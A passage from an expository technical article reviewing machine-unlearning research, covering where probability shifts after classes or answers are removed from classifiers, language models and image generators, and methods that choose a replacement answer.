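These percentages don't measure how many automobiles each network calls trucks, because the test uses the truck logit. "Truck" can still be the top answer when its logit is unusually low, as long as the others are lower. Baumhauer and colleagues had a similar problem when they cut off the airplane unit. A detector using the remaining logits for airplane images could tell these networks from retrained ones about 80% of the time. Adding the same amount to all the remaining logits lowered this to about 57%, close to guessing, without changing any answers. A low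 score on the nearest-class test therefore shows that a network differs from a retrained one, but finding which classes it substitutes requires counting its answers. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025), a dissertation on the same work, reports such a count for the tilted method, which classified most automobiles as trucks and a few as ships, as retraining did.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also trained towards the forecast with different values of $\beta$ in separate runs on automobiles, which shows how much the tilt adds. The retrained network scored 90.1%.

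| $\beta$ | Automobiles that pass as trucks | Accuracy on the other classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (plain rescaling) | 47.2% | 94.4% |
| 5 | 76.1% | 94.4% |
| 10 | 82.1% | 94.3% |
| 15 | 87.8% | 93.8% |
| 20 | 98.6% | 77.7% |

Plain rescaling reached only about half the retrained score. The strongest tilt overshot it and badly damaged the rest of the network.

### Passing the usual tests with the wrong substitute

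Researchers usually judge class unlearning by accuracy on the remaining classes, accuracy on the removed class, and the result of a membership inference attack, which tries to detect whether an image was in the training data. The table below gives the attack result as the percentage of the removed class's training images that the attack classified as not in the training data. The retrained network scores 100%, so a good result is close to that. All figures are averages over removing each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn.

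| Network | Accuracy, remaining classes | Accuracy, removed class | Membership inference | Nearest-class test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained | 94.8% | 0% | 100% | 95.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 85.6% | 0% | 96.5% | 84.8% |
| SalUn | 92.1% | 0% | 96.3% | 9.6% |
| Tilted | 94.3% | 0% | 97.7% | 95.8% |

SalUn looks better than fine-tuning and not far from retraining on the first three numbers, but only the last column shows how differently it treats the removed images.

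*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) reports how a network classified images of a deleted class after unlearning with SalUn. When automobile was the deleted class, the network classified no automobiles correctly and labelled 96% of them as birds. When horse was deleted, it labelled most horses as ships, and when truck was deleted, it labelled most trucks as airplanes. In all ten cases, the most common substitute was the next class in CIFAR-10's alphabetical list, with truck, the last class, wrapping around to airplane.

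Habbati and colleagues attribute this pattern to the geometry of the network's representations, but the order of the list of classes explains it better. Random wrong labels would spread automobiles over nine classes, so their program probably gave each image the next label in the list instead. Anyone who had seen the labels used in training could have predicted "bird", even though nothing about how automobiles look suggests it.

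Similarity still had some influence on CIFAR-100. For seven of the ten classes removed with SalUn, the model most often answered with the next class in the list, such as lizard for lion and pickup truck for pear. For the other three, it most often chose a similar class: streetcar for bus, whale for dolphin and willow tree for maple tree. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, so the model may have learned the new labels less well.

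A formula from Zhou and colleagues makes clear what the usual tests miss. Let $p$ be the output we want for a removed image and $q$ the network's actual output. The difference between them splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathrm{KL}(p^{b}\,\|\,q^{b}) + (1-p_r)\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,\hat q)$$

In the first part, $p^b$ and $q^b$ each contain two probabilities, one for the removed class and one for all the other classes combined. In the second, $\hat p$ and $\hat q$ describe how the remaining probability is divided among those other classes. Accuracy on the removed class depends mostly on the first part, and which class the network predicts instead depends on the second. Relabelling trains the network to put all the probability on one chosen class, so nothing in the training preserves the original ratios among the others.

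The networks also differ internally. Habbati and colleagues measured how tightly the removed class's images cluster in the second-to-last layer, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was 0.66 in the original networks, 0.62 after SalUn and −0.09 after retraining. Plots by Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues show that automobiles sit among the trucks in a retrained network, so the network labels them as trucks. After SalUn, they still form a separate group, to which training can attach almost any label.

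### Measuring similarity

The tilted forecast needs a similarity score for each remaining class. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues compute it from the class weight vectors in the original network's last layer, the $w_i$ in the formula for a classifier's logits. They reduce these vectors to their main directions of variation, compute the cosine between the removed class's vector and each remaining class's vector, and convert the cosines to scores between 0 and 1 with a softmax.

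For automobile, the three highest cosines were 0.937 for truck, 0.922 for ship and 0.919 for airplane. The order is sensible, but the gaps are tiny, so the real tilt is much milder than in the invented example. Equal weights would give each of the nine remaining classes 0.11, and the default settings raise truck only to 0.15. In the example, a tilt of that size would move truck from 0.60 to roughly 0.68 rather than 0.94. The milder tilt still raised the nearest-class score from 47.2% to 82.1%. This may be because the test counts images that cross a threshold, so a small rise in the truck logit can push many of them past it.

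Scoring similarity separately for each image worked less well, even though a van looks more like a truck than a sports car does. When the researchers measured how far each image's internal representation was from the average of every remaining class, the nearest-class score fell to 65.6%, further from the retrained network's 90.1%. Their explanation is that a retrained network treats nearly all images of the missing class alike, so scores for individual images add differences that retraining doesn't produce.

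The comparison is imperfect because the version with a score per image also used a different measure of distance. But class-level scores based on Euclidean distance reached 77.8%, so the change of measure probably explains only part of the drop.

Human categories aren't always a good guide to the nearest class either. CIFAR-100 groups beavers with otters, seals, dolphins and whales as aquatic mammals, but in the retrained networks the class nearest to beaver was shrew, which belongs to the small mammals group. As with the damaged network that placed fruit near household objects, distances inside the network are likely to be a better guide than human categories.

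### Small images and known classes

The nearest-class results all come from datasets with images of about 30 by 30 pixels and at most 100 classes. Kodge and colleagues also removed classes from networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of full-sized photographs. Retraining those networks was impractical, so there was no reference for checking where images from the removed classes should have gone.

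The test also finds the nearest class from retrained networks, so its scores don't show whether someone could have named that class in advance. The cosines for automobile suggest it was possible there, since truck came first. A stronger check would rank every class's neighbours in the original network and count how often the top one became the main substitute.

Another weakness is that the best tilt strength, $\beta$, may differ between classes. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues fixed $\beta$ at 10 for every network and image set in their main comparison, which is a fair way to test a forecast, but a value of 15 came closer to the results of retraining when the deleted class was automobiles.

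Even with a good match on the nearest class, a stronger membership attack could distinguish networks unlearned with the tilted method from retrained ones 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Small errors also seem to accumulate when several classes are removed one after another. On CIFAR-100, the average nearest-class score fell from 96.3% after one removal to 87.1% after ten.

Both forecasts describe what a retrained network would do, so they apply to an unlearned network only if its unlearning method imitates retraining. Anyone who uses them in an audit therefore has to know which method the developer chose. The forecasts also require the removed concept to have its own output unit and a fixed list of alternatives, and a language model has neither for a topic such as Harry Potter. Still, when training makes one of a language model's answers less probable, others must become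 more probable. In what researchers call the squeezing effect, the lost probability goes to answers that were already likely.

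## Where the probability goes when a language model's answer is trained down

The simplest unlearning methods for language models train the unwanted answer down. How hard they push affects where the lost probability goes.

### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by minimising the loss

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

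Here $x$ is a question from the forget set $F$, and $y$ is the answer to forget. The probability that the model with current weights $\theta$ gives exactly that answer is $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget set. A logarithm has no lower limit, so the loss can always fall further, and training keeps lowering the probability of an answer that the model already almost never gives.

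Negative preference optimization (NPO) adds a brake:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_o(y\mid x)}$$

$\pi_o$ is the original model, so the ratio $r$ starts at 1 and falls as the answer becomes less likely. The constant $\beta$ sets how soon the brake takes hold. This loss can't fall below zero. Differentiating it shows that an NPO step is the gradient-ascent step for the same answer multiplied by

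$$w=\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

At the start $w = 1$, so the two methods begin identically. With $\beta = 0.1$, $w$ falls to 0.18 by the time $r$ reaches $10^{-10}$. For a 20-token answer, $r$ gets that small when each token's probability has fallen only to about a third of its original value.

### How one update changes the other answers

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a formula for how a single training step on one input changes a model's predictions on another. If the model trains on input $x_u$ with answer $y_u$, its log-probabilities on an input $x_o$ change by approximately

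$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot\mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, A(x_o)\,K(x_o,x_u)\,G(x_u,y_u)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- $G$, the loss term, gives the direction of the push. In ordinary training it is the model's current probabilities minus the target, which is 1 for the right token and 0 for the rest. Gradient ascent flips the sign, so the trained token's logit goes down and every other token's logit goes up in proportion to its current probability.
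- $K$, the similarity term, carries the push over to other inputs. It is large when the same weights influence the logits on both. In a network that reads handwritten digits, for example, training on a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for images of a 9, because the two look alike.
- $A$, the softmax term, turns changes in logits into changes in log-probability. It subtracts the average change, weighted by probability, so a token gains only if its logit rises by more than that average.

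The formula holds for small steps, and Ren and Sutherland also assume that the relative influence of one input on others stays fairly stable during training. The calculation is complicated for a whole answer because each token depends on the ones before it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies the formula to models that refuse harmless requests, therefore follows only the first token of the reply.

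### One update worked through

For a single input, Ren and Sutherland simplify further by letting only the last layer learn. One step of gradient ascent on token $y$ then changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_y = -s(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta z_i = +s\,p_i \quad (i\neq y)$$

where $s$ is the step size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model completes "She writes her books in" with "English" 70% of the time, "Chinese" 20%, "French" 8% and "Latin" 2%. A developer trains "English" down with $s = 2$. Its logit falls by 0.6, while the others rise by 0.40, 0.16 and 0.04. Multiplying each probability by $e$ to the power of its change gives 0.384, 0.298, 0.094 and 0.021, and dividing by their total gives the second row of the table. The next two rows repeat the step.

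| | English | Chinese | French | Latin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 70.0% | 20.0% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| After one step | 48.2% | 37.4% | 11.8% | 2.6% |
| After two steps | 15.0% | 69.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% |
| After three steps | 0.9% | 92.6% | 5.6% | 0.8% |
| Proportional rescaling | 0.9% | 66.1% | 26.4% | 6.6% |

All three alternatives gain probability at first. By the third step, "Chinese" is also taking probability from "French" and "Latin", which both end up below where they started. The last row shows the prediction from the rescaling rule for classifiers, which correctly ranks "Chinese" first among the alternatives but puts its share much too low.

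This concentration of probability on the most likely alternative is called the squeezing effect. In the simplified model, Ren and Sutherland prove that the trained-down token always loses probability and that the most likely other token always gains. The effect on the remaining tokens depends on the starting distribution. If all tokens start out equally likely, the others share the gain equally. If one other token already has nearly all the probability, it gains and all the rest lose.

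Squeezing is strongest when the trained-down answer was already unlikely. Training down "Latin" instead, with the same step size, raises "English" from 70% to 88% and cuts "Chinese" from 20% to 9%, though neither was trained directly. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) describes the same effect in models that handle images and text, and calls such answers "easy negatives". In unlearning, the target is usually the most likely answer at first, but it becomes an easy negative as training succeeds, so gradient ascent pushes hardest when the target has the least probability left to remove.

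### What rises and what falls in real models

Ren and Sutherland tested the theory on language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. NPO uses only the rejected answers. For 500 prompts, Ren and Sutherland tracked the probability of many kinds of reply, including the two training answers, rewordings of both, answers to other questions, and random words.

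After a while, every reply the researchers tracked was becoming less likely, even the preferred one. The probability had moved to the token the model already ranked first at each position. The summed log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight rounds of training, faster than ordinary training had raised that of the preferred answers. When they first made the rejected answers more likely and then ran DPO, the top tokens gained probability more slowly and the other replies lost less, as the theory predicts.

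Rewordings of the rejected answer lost probability faster than rewordings of the preferred one, although the model had trained on neither. This is the most useful result here for the neighbour hypothesis, because it shows that training an answer down also pushes down similar replies, through the similarity term. A semantic neighbour takes over only if it was already likely enough for its gain from softmax to outweigh that effect.

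### Gibberish or the same fact in other words

Li and colleagues extended the study of the squeezing effect to unlearning, using the TOFU benchmark. It contains 4,000 question-answer pairs written by GPT-4 about 200 invented authors, with 20 pairs for each. Because the authors don't exist, a model can learn about them only from this data. Researchers first train a model on all the pairs, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them.

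When Li and colleagues used gradient ascent to unlearn a 10% forget set from Llama 3.2 1B, the model endlessly repeated "always always always". It did this on far more than the forget set. In examples from the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the model gave the same reply when asked which city the Acropolis is in and who wrote *Norwegian Wood*.

After NPO, the model still gave the same language as its answer and changed only the wording, as in its reply "She mainly writes in English" about Hsiao Yun-Hwa. The probability of the original sentence had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, and a measure of word overlap from 1.00 to 0.20, so the training succeeded by the usual metrics. The loss targets only one sentence, but many others also give English as the answer, and these were among the most likely remaining outputs.

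To find out whether this was typical, Li and colleagues ran two experiments:

1. They drew varied answers to the forget-set questions from the original model and sorted them into the most likely 20%, the next 40% and the least likely 40%. Another language model rated how close each answer was in meaning to the one to forget.
2. They tracked the log-probability of each group while gradient ascent or NPO trained the original answers down.

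The likeliest group of answers was also the closest in meaning to the answer being trained down. The NPO model's answers were nearly as close as that group and closer than the middle group, while a retrained model's answers were much further away. Early in training, both gradient ascent and NPO made the likeliest group more probable. This increase lasted under NPO, but under gradient ascent it later collapsed along with the rest of the model's abilities.

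The ratings are weaker evidence than the probability curves, which don't depend on them. The instructions to the rating model contradictorily define 5 as both successful unlearning and identical meaning. Some of the printed leaks are doubtful too. When asked how an author's birthplace, Baghdad, influenced his work, the NPO model replied that the city's history and culture had shaped his writing, which anyone could have guessed from the question. In three of seven further examples, the question supplies most of the supposedly leaked content. In the other four, the model reproduced details that aren't in the question, such as the book title "The Village That Vanished" and the fact that an author grew up in Beijing.

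### One likely answer or several

In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared the five most probable next tokens before and after unlearning, using questions that asked for invented private details such as email and postal addresses. The patterns differed between two models.

In Llama 2 7B, several tokens started with sizeable probabilities. Training first suppressed the top token, and the runner-up took its place. The NPO model was at this stage when it was examined. With further suppression, the runner-up fell as well and the probability moved to tokens unrelated to the question, as in the model after gradient ascent. In Gemma 2 2B, a single token held most of the probability. Suppressing it left no strong runner-up, and the probability scattered more evenly over random tokens.

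This is compatible with Ren and Sutherland's finding that a sharply peaked distribution makes squeezing worse. In their case, the peak is an answer that the training leaves alone, so it collects all the displaced probability, whereas in Gemma the peak was the answer that the training removed. The outcome depends on the shape of the distribution without the target. If one of the remaining answers clearly leads, it should take over, but if the remainder is flat, no candidate has much of an advantage.

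The evidence for this reading is thin. Xu and colleagues compared two models that differ in much besides the shape of their distributions, and they show the top tokens for only a few examples. Calling the output "random" can also mislead. Asked how fans could contact an invented writer called Priya Gupta, Llama 2 answered "at at at" after either method. The model favored the same token at successive positions, although nobody could have predicted that token from the question. On a TOFU question, a model trained with NPO produced a string of line breaks. The same loss gave Li and colleagues fluent sentences, so the kind of substitute also depends on the model and the strength of the training.

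Even so, these results suggest a way to predict substitutes that needs only the original model. One would sample many answers to a question, set aside the target, and look at what remains:

- If rewordings of the target lead, mild training will probably produce a rewording.
- If a different answer clearly leads, that answer is the best forecast.
- If nothing leads, the exact substitute is hard to predict, and gibberish is more likely.

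Strong training weakens all three forecasts because it can destroy the preferences they rely on. Training on a retain set may also shift those preferences. Ren and Sutherland found that ordinary training on many questions made a model more likely to answer one question with the answer to another. A model asked about a forgotten author could therefore give a retained author's details, much as patients with semantic dementia produced recently practised words. None of these studies checked for this.

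None of these studies recorded the leading alternative for each question and counted how often it became the new answer. Li and colleagues tracked groups of answers, which helps predict the group a new answer will come from but not its exact words. Candidate answers can also be close in probability. When Xu and colleagues stored their models' weights in a less precise number format, the measured rate of forgetting dropped by 9.7% after gradient ascent and by 18.2% after NPO, without any further training.

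### When the opposite answer gains

In preference training, the probability sometimes goes to an answer with the opposite meaning. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the general effect likelihood displacement, in which the preferred answer also becomes less likely, even as the gap between it and the rejected answer widens as intended. Their simplest case is a single prompt with a statement that the model accepts or rejects in one token.

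| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred answer | Among the tokens that gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" in other spellings |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The figures are the lowest values reached during training, averaged over ten prompts. The change in the first row is harmless, because " yes" with a space in front means the same as "Yes". In the other two rows, the researchers trained the model to prefer one way of saying no, or yes, over another, and it moved towards the opposite answer.

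The explanation lies in the vectors that the last layer uses to score tokens, the $w_i$ of the classifier formula. Razin and colleagues prove that, in this one-token case, the log-probability of any third token $v$ grows at a rate that depends on

$$w_v\cdot(w_{\text{preferred}}-w_{\text{rejected}})$$

plus an amount that is the same for every third token. If the two answers are similar, subtraction removes most of what they share. Suppose, with made-up vectors, that the first number stands for agreement and the second for how ordinary the word is. "No" is (−1, 1) and "Never" is (−1.5, 0), so the difference is (0.5, 1). "Yes" at (1, 1) then scores 1.5, while "Nope" at (−1, 0.5) scores 0. The disagreement has largely cancelled out, and the push towards an ordinary word helps "Yes" more than it helps a synonym of "No".

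The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often, training it on pairs of answers it had written. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the training favored one refusal over another. But the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and in Gemma-2B-IT it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

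They also found a way to identify the troublesome pairs in advance. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES} = H^+\cdot H^- - \|H^+\|^2$$

where $H^+$ is the sum of the model's last internal representations over the tokens of the preferred answer, and $H^-$ is the same sum for the rejected one. A higher score means more similar answers. The researchers took sets of 512 pairs at five levels of the score and trained on each set separately. The higher the score, the further the preferred answers fell, in exactly that order. Two other measures, the number of edits that turn one answer into the other and the similarity of their final representations alone, failed to predict the fall. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, after correcting for length, prevented the loss of refusals.

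CHES predicts how far the preferred answer's probability will fall, but not what will replace it. The formula with $w_v$ does bear on the replacement, but for longer answers Razin and colleagues found it hard to describe which replies gain probability. Unlearning with gradient ascent or NPO has no preferred answer to subtract from, so the result for "No" and "Never" doesn't directly apply. That result still shows that a model's geometry can favour a substitute that no list of synonyms would contain. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) takes a similar approach to another kind of training, using a score to identify harmful tokens before the weights change.

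### Likely answers and near ones

Likely answers are often close in meaning to the original, because a well-trained model gives high probability to several versions of the same fact. That is why Li and colleagues found that the likeliest answers were the closest to the original. But a likely answer can also have a different meaning. "Yes" and "No" are both likely replies to the same question and mean opposite things. The word "the", which replaced "magic" after "Harry Potter studies", is likely almost anywhere but isn't close in meaning to any particular word. Conversely, a faithful rewording in unusual language is close in meaning but so improbable that it may never appear.

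Training can also link replies that a reader would not consider similar. Ren and Sutherland measured how much training on one reply raised the probability of others, and found that replies written by ChatGPT strongly influenced one another regardless of content. They suggest that the shared style works as a kind of fingerprint. A substitute could therefore resemble the removed answer in style rather than meaning, and a sentence encoder that compares only meaning would miss the resemblance.

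This fits the naming errors in semantic dementia, where familiar words replaced lost ones more readily than distance alone would predict. In a language model, each candidate's availability is its probability, which researchers can measure before changing the model.

### Training down the alternatives too

If probability escapes to the model's other likely answers, a developer can train those down as well. Li and colleagues call this bootstrapping and offer two versions. BS-T works on single tokens and spreads the downward push over the target and the model's own top candidates:

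$$t = (1-\lambda)\,e_y+\lambda\,q$$

Here $e_y$ is 1 for the token to forget and 0 for all others, $q$ is the model's current distribution over its $k$ most likely tokens, rescaled to sum to one, and $\lambda$ sets how much of the downward push those $k$ tokens receive. BS-S works on whole answers, sampling several replies from the model and adding them to the forget set.

The table shows results for forgetting 10% of TOFU and for WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The TOFU score combines forgetting with general usefulness, and higher is better. Guessing would give 25% on WMDP. MMLU tests general academic knowledge. RMU is a method that disrupts internal representations.

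| Method | TOFU, Llama 3.2 1B | TOFU, Llama 3.1 8B | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.16 | 0.02 | 64% | 45% | 58% |
| Retrained | 0.64 | 0.65 | – | – | – |
| NPO | 0.58 | 0.63 | 27% | 30% | 44% |
| RMU | 0.58 | 0.62 | 29% | 27% | 55% |
| BS-T | 0.59 | 0.63 | 26% | 28% | 52% |
| BS-S | 0.61 | 0.64 | 26% | 27% | 54% |

The gains on TOFU are small. On WMDP, bootstrapping preserved much more general knowledge than NPO, but only about as much as RMU. When Li and colleagues unlearned just 1% of TOFU from the 8B model, BS-S still fell well short of retraining, scoring 0.49 against 0.62. A multiple-choice score near 25% shows only that the model no longer picks the right option, not what it would write in answer to an open-ended question.

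Li and colleagues report that both versions steadily lowered the target and the most likely alternatives together. The simplified last-layer model doesn't explain why BS-T would lower the alternatives. If the top $k$ tokens hold nearly all the probability, $q$ is nearly the same as the model's full distribution. The logit of each alternative then rises by $(1-\lambda)s\,p_i$, and the target's falls by $(1-\lambda)s(1-p_y)$. This is plain gradient ascent with a smaller step, 20% smaller at the researchers' preferred setting of $\lambda = 0.2$. The reported drop in the alternatives may come from effects that this calculation leaves out, such as weights that many answers share. Li and colleagues' theory doesn't settle the question, because their theorem and its proof give opposite signs for the extra term.

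Wherever it comes from, the suppressed probability has to end up in some reply. Li and colleagues print answers that show several destinations:

- Asked about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's language, the BS-T model said she writes in "the Taiwanese dialect". This is a semantic neighbour, and a wrong answer that a reader might well believe.
- Asked whether Aysha Al-Hashim's books exist in other languages, it said they are available in many, which is vaguer than the original list of French, Spanish and Arabic but still true to it.
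- Asked for another book like "The Town That Drowned", the BS-S model offered "The Streetpiece That Split", which keeps the pattern of the title in the question and fills it with near-nonsense.
- On the question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's language, BS-S began a normal sentence and broke down into hyphenated fragments.

Training down the leading alternatives therefore shifts the problem to lower-ranked answers. These are less likely and usually less revealing, but there are more of them, and the model has had less training on them. To know which answer will take over, a developer has to train the model towards a particular replacement as well as suppress the old answers.

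## Removal methods that choose the replacement

Training an answer down leaves the model to find its own substitute. Redirection supplies one, the anchor concept. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELECT*, write the goal of redirection for image generators in a general form that also fits many methods for language models. With slightly simpler symbols, training minimises

$$L(\theta) = D\big(f_\theta(c),\, f_o(a)\big) + \lambda\, D\big(f_\theta(R),\, f_o(R)\big)$$

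Here $f_o$ is the frozen original model, and $f_\theta$ is the copy being trained. The removed concept is $c$, the anchor is $a$, and $R$ is a set of other concepts. $D$ measures how far apart two outputs are, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the terms. The first term is zero when the output of $f_\theta$ for $c$ matches the output of $f_o$ for $a$, and the second is zero when the two models' outputs match for every concept in $R$.

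The first term also lets us predict what the new model will do with "zebra" if training succeeds, by giving the original model the anchor instead. The neighbour hypothesis will therefore look right if the anchor is "horse" and wrong if it is "bus", even though the zebra's neighbours are the same in both cases. The classifier that called automobiles birds after relabelling is an example, since "bird" was in effect the anchor.

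### Generic names for Harry Potter

The method that Eldan and Russinovich used in 2023 is an early version for language models, without the second term. It has four steps:

1. GPT-4 read passages from the books, listed expressions peculiar to them, and suggested a generic replacement for each. The resulting dictionary had about 1,500 entries, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts, "Skyball" for Quidditch and "Tom" for Ron.
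2. The researchers put the replacements into the text and recorded the original model's logits for the next token at every position.
3. They trained a second copy of the model further on the books. This "reinforced" model thinks of Harry Potter at the slightest hint, so any token it favours more strongly is probably specific to the books. They lowered the logits of those tokens.
4. They trained the original model on the real text, with the top remaining token at each position as the correct answer.

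Step 3 uses the formula

$$v_{\text{target}} = v_{\text{swapped}} - 5\,\max\big(0,\; v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{swapped}}\big)$$

where $v_{\text{swapped}}$ holds the logits from step 2. The answers to learn therefore come from the model's own predictions, and needn't match the dictionary. In one passage, they were "Jack" in place of "Harry", "her" in place of "Ron" and "gaze" in place of "wands".

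Swapping names also teaches the model that when Harry walks up to someone and says "my name is", the next word is "Jon". To avoid this, the researchers left each term out of the training after its first appearance in a block of text.

The replies below come from prompts that describe something in the books without naming it, except for the one about fictional schools.

| What the prompt asks for | Original model | Altered model |
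| --- | --- | --- |
| Special transport for wizards in need | Knight Bus | Magic Express |
| The building run by goblins | Gringotts Wizarding Bank | the Academy of Magic |
| What Harry sees in the mirror | His parents | His own soul |
| Famous fictional schools | Hogwarts School of Witchcraft and Wizardry | Hogwarts School for Magic, from the "Harry Hex" series |
| The insult for people with non-magical parents | Mudblood | Mudblood |

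The first three answers are roughly what someone might guess if they knew only that this was a story about wizards. The training was meant to produce such guesses, so you could predict the kind of answer from the method, but not the wording or odd details such as goblins running an academy. It also helps that the first two prompts mention wizards.

The last two answers are leaks. Eldan and Russinovich suspect that such leaks come from training data about the Harry Potter world other than the books themselves. Their forget set didn't cover that data. Leaks were rare, however. On 300 prompts, a score for familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007.

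### Answering like a novice

A dictionary of names works for a fantasy series, but a subject such as virology has few invented words to swap. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, let the model supply its own anchor. They put one of two introductions before a text, describing its writer either as an expert in the subject or as a novice. The model then learns the distribution

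$$P_{\text{target}}(x) \propto P(x)\left(\frac{P(x \mid \text{novice})}{P(x \mid \text{expert})}\right)^{\eta}$$

where $x$ is the next token and $\eta$ sets the strength. Here is an example with invented numbers for the prompt "Harry Potter goes to school at".

| | Hogwarts | Eton | a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| With the expert introduction | 90% | 6% | 4% |
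| With the novice introduction | 45% | 15% | 40% |
| Target, $\eta = 1$ | 24% | 15% | 61% |
| Target, $\eta = 2$ | 2% | 6% | 92% |

Copying the novice would leave "Hogwarts" in first place, because the model imitates a novice poorly. Dividing by the expert's probabilities moves the target further from the expert's predictions. The most likely substitute is the token with the best combination of original probability and novice-to-expert ratio. All of these numbers are available before training starts.

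On the language model Zephyr-7B, the method lowered the score on the WMDP biology questions from 64.4% to 29.7%, close to guessing. To check fluency, Gandikota and colleagues used another language model to measure the perplexity of the altered model's text. Perplexity, which is lower when text is easier to predict, rose from 6.0 to 10.9, compared with 24.8 for RMU, the method that disrupts internal representations.

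They conclude that their method produces more fluent text, but RMU did better on two versions of Llama 3 8B, scoring 4.1 and 3.0 against 4.5 and 7.4 (lower is more fluent). RMU also left much more of the biology knowledge in those models, so its text may have been fluent partly because it had changed the models less.

### Erasing "English springer" from an image generator

Most research on anchors concerns diffusion models that generate images, such as Stable Diffusion. These models start from random noise and remove some of it at each step, using the prompt to predict which part is noise. To erase a concept, a developer trains the model so that its noise prediction for a prompt containing the concept matches its original prediction for the anchor. Early methods typically used the same anchor for every concept, such as "a photo" or an empty prompt.

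Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, measured what that choice does to other concepts. They picked 25 things in five groups: dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment. After erasing one concept $e$, they generated 500 images of each concept $j$ and counted how often an image classifier had $j$ among its top five guesses. With $G_o$ for this share in the original model and $G_e$ for the share after the erasure, the effect on $j$ is

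$$\Delta(e,j) = G_o(j) - G_e(j)$$

They did this for one erased concept at a time and treated the results as a graph, in which an arrow from $e$ to $j$ has strength $\Delta(e,j)$.

Erasing "English springer" with an empty prompt as the anchor reduced its share to zero. The model also became much worse at drawing the other four dogs (Clumber spaniel, English setter, Blenheim spaniel and Border collie), but it drew nearly everything else as well as before.

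The two exceptions were "bell cote", a small structure that holds a church bell, and "oboe". Neither is related to spaniels, but the classifier had recognised only about 60% of their images before the erasure, compared with nearly 100% for most other concepts. Both got worse whatever the researchers erased, including Taylor Swift and Van Gogh. In a newer version of Stable Diffusion, the two concepts affected this way were "bell cote" and "projector". How well the original model draws a concept therefore seems to predict this kind of spillover better than the concept's meaning does. This may be because the classifier only barely recognises many of these images, so even a small change makes it miss them.

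The arrows also differ in strength by direction, since erasing one concept can harm a second more than erasing the second harms the first. Distance alone can't explain this, just as it couldn't explain why patients call sheep "dog" more readily than they call dogs "sheep".

### Empty, general and nearby anchors

Bui and colleagues then erased one concept from each group with seven different anchors. For "English springer", these were a synonym, two other breeds, the general concept "dog", two unrelated things and an empty prompt. The synonym harmed other concepts least but was the worst at removing the target, since it produces the same kind of picture. The unrelated anchors harmed other concepts about as much as the empty prompt did. In all five groups, the anchor that preserved other concepts best, apart from synonyms, was a close relative of the target, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English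 springer" or "moving van" for "garbage truck".

This is probably because replacing one spaniel with another changes the shared weights less than replacing it with nothing in particular. The graph shows which concepts the altered model can still draw, but not what it draws when asked for an English springer.

From these results, Bui and colleagues built a method that searches for the anchor during training:

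$$\min_\theta \max_a \Big[\,\|\epsilon_\theta(c)-\epsilon_o(a)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\epsilon_\theta(a)-\epsilon_o(a)\|^2\Big]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the predicted noise. The search looks for the anchor that maximizes the sum. A synonym makes the first part small, so the search avoids synonyms. The second part is large for concepts that the erasure disturbs, which are mostly close relatives of the erased concept. The anchor can also be a weighted mixture of several concepts. That makes the substitute harder to predict from outside, because even the developer doesn't know the anchor until training has run.

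Zhang and colleagues compared types of anchor on ten concepts, keeping everything else the same. Anchors that overlapped with the target in meaning removed it least well, and unrelated anchors did the most damage to its neighbours and to other concepts. The best compromise was what they call a sibling: a concept in the same category whose defining features rule out those of the target. They choose one in three steps:

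1. A language model suggests siblings.
2. A second model checks how strongly each sibling evokes words associated with the target. For "blood", these might be "red", "wound" and "stain". The method discards siblings that evoke them too strongly, because they tend to bring the target back.
3. The method puts each remaining sibling into prompts in place of the target and picks the one that reads most naturally. The next best siblings join the concepts to protect.

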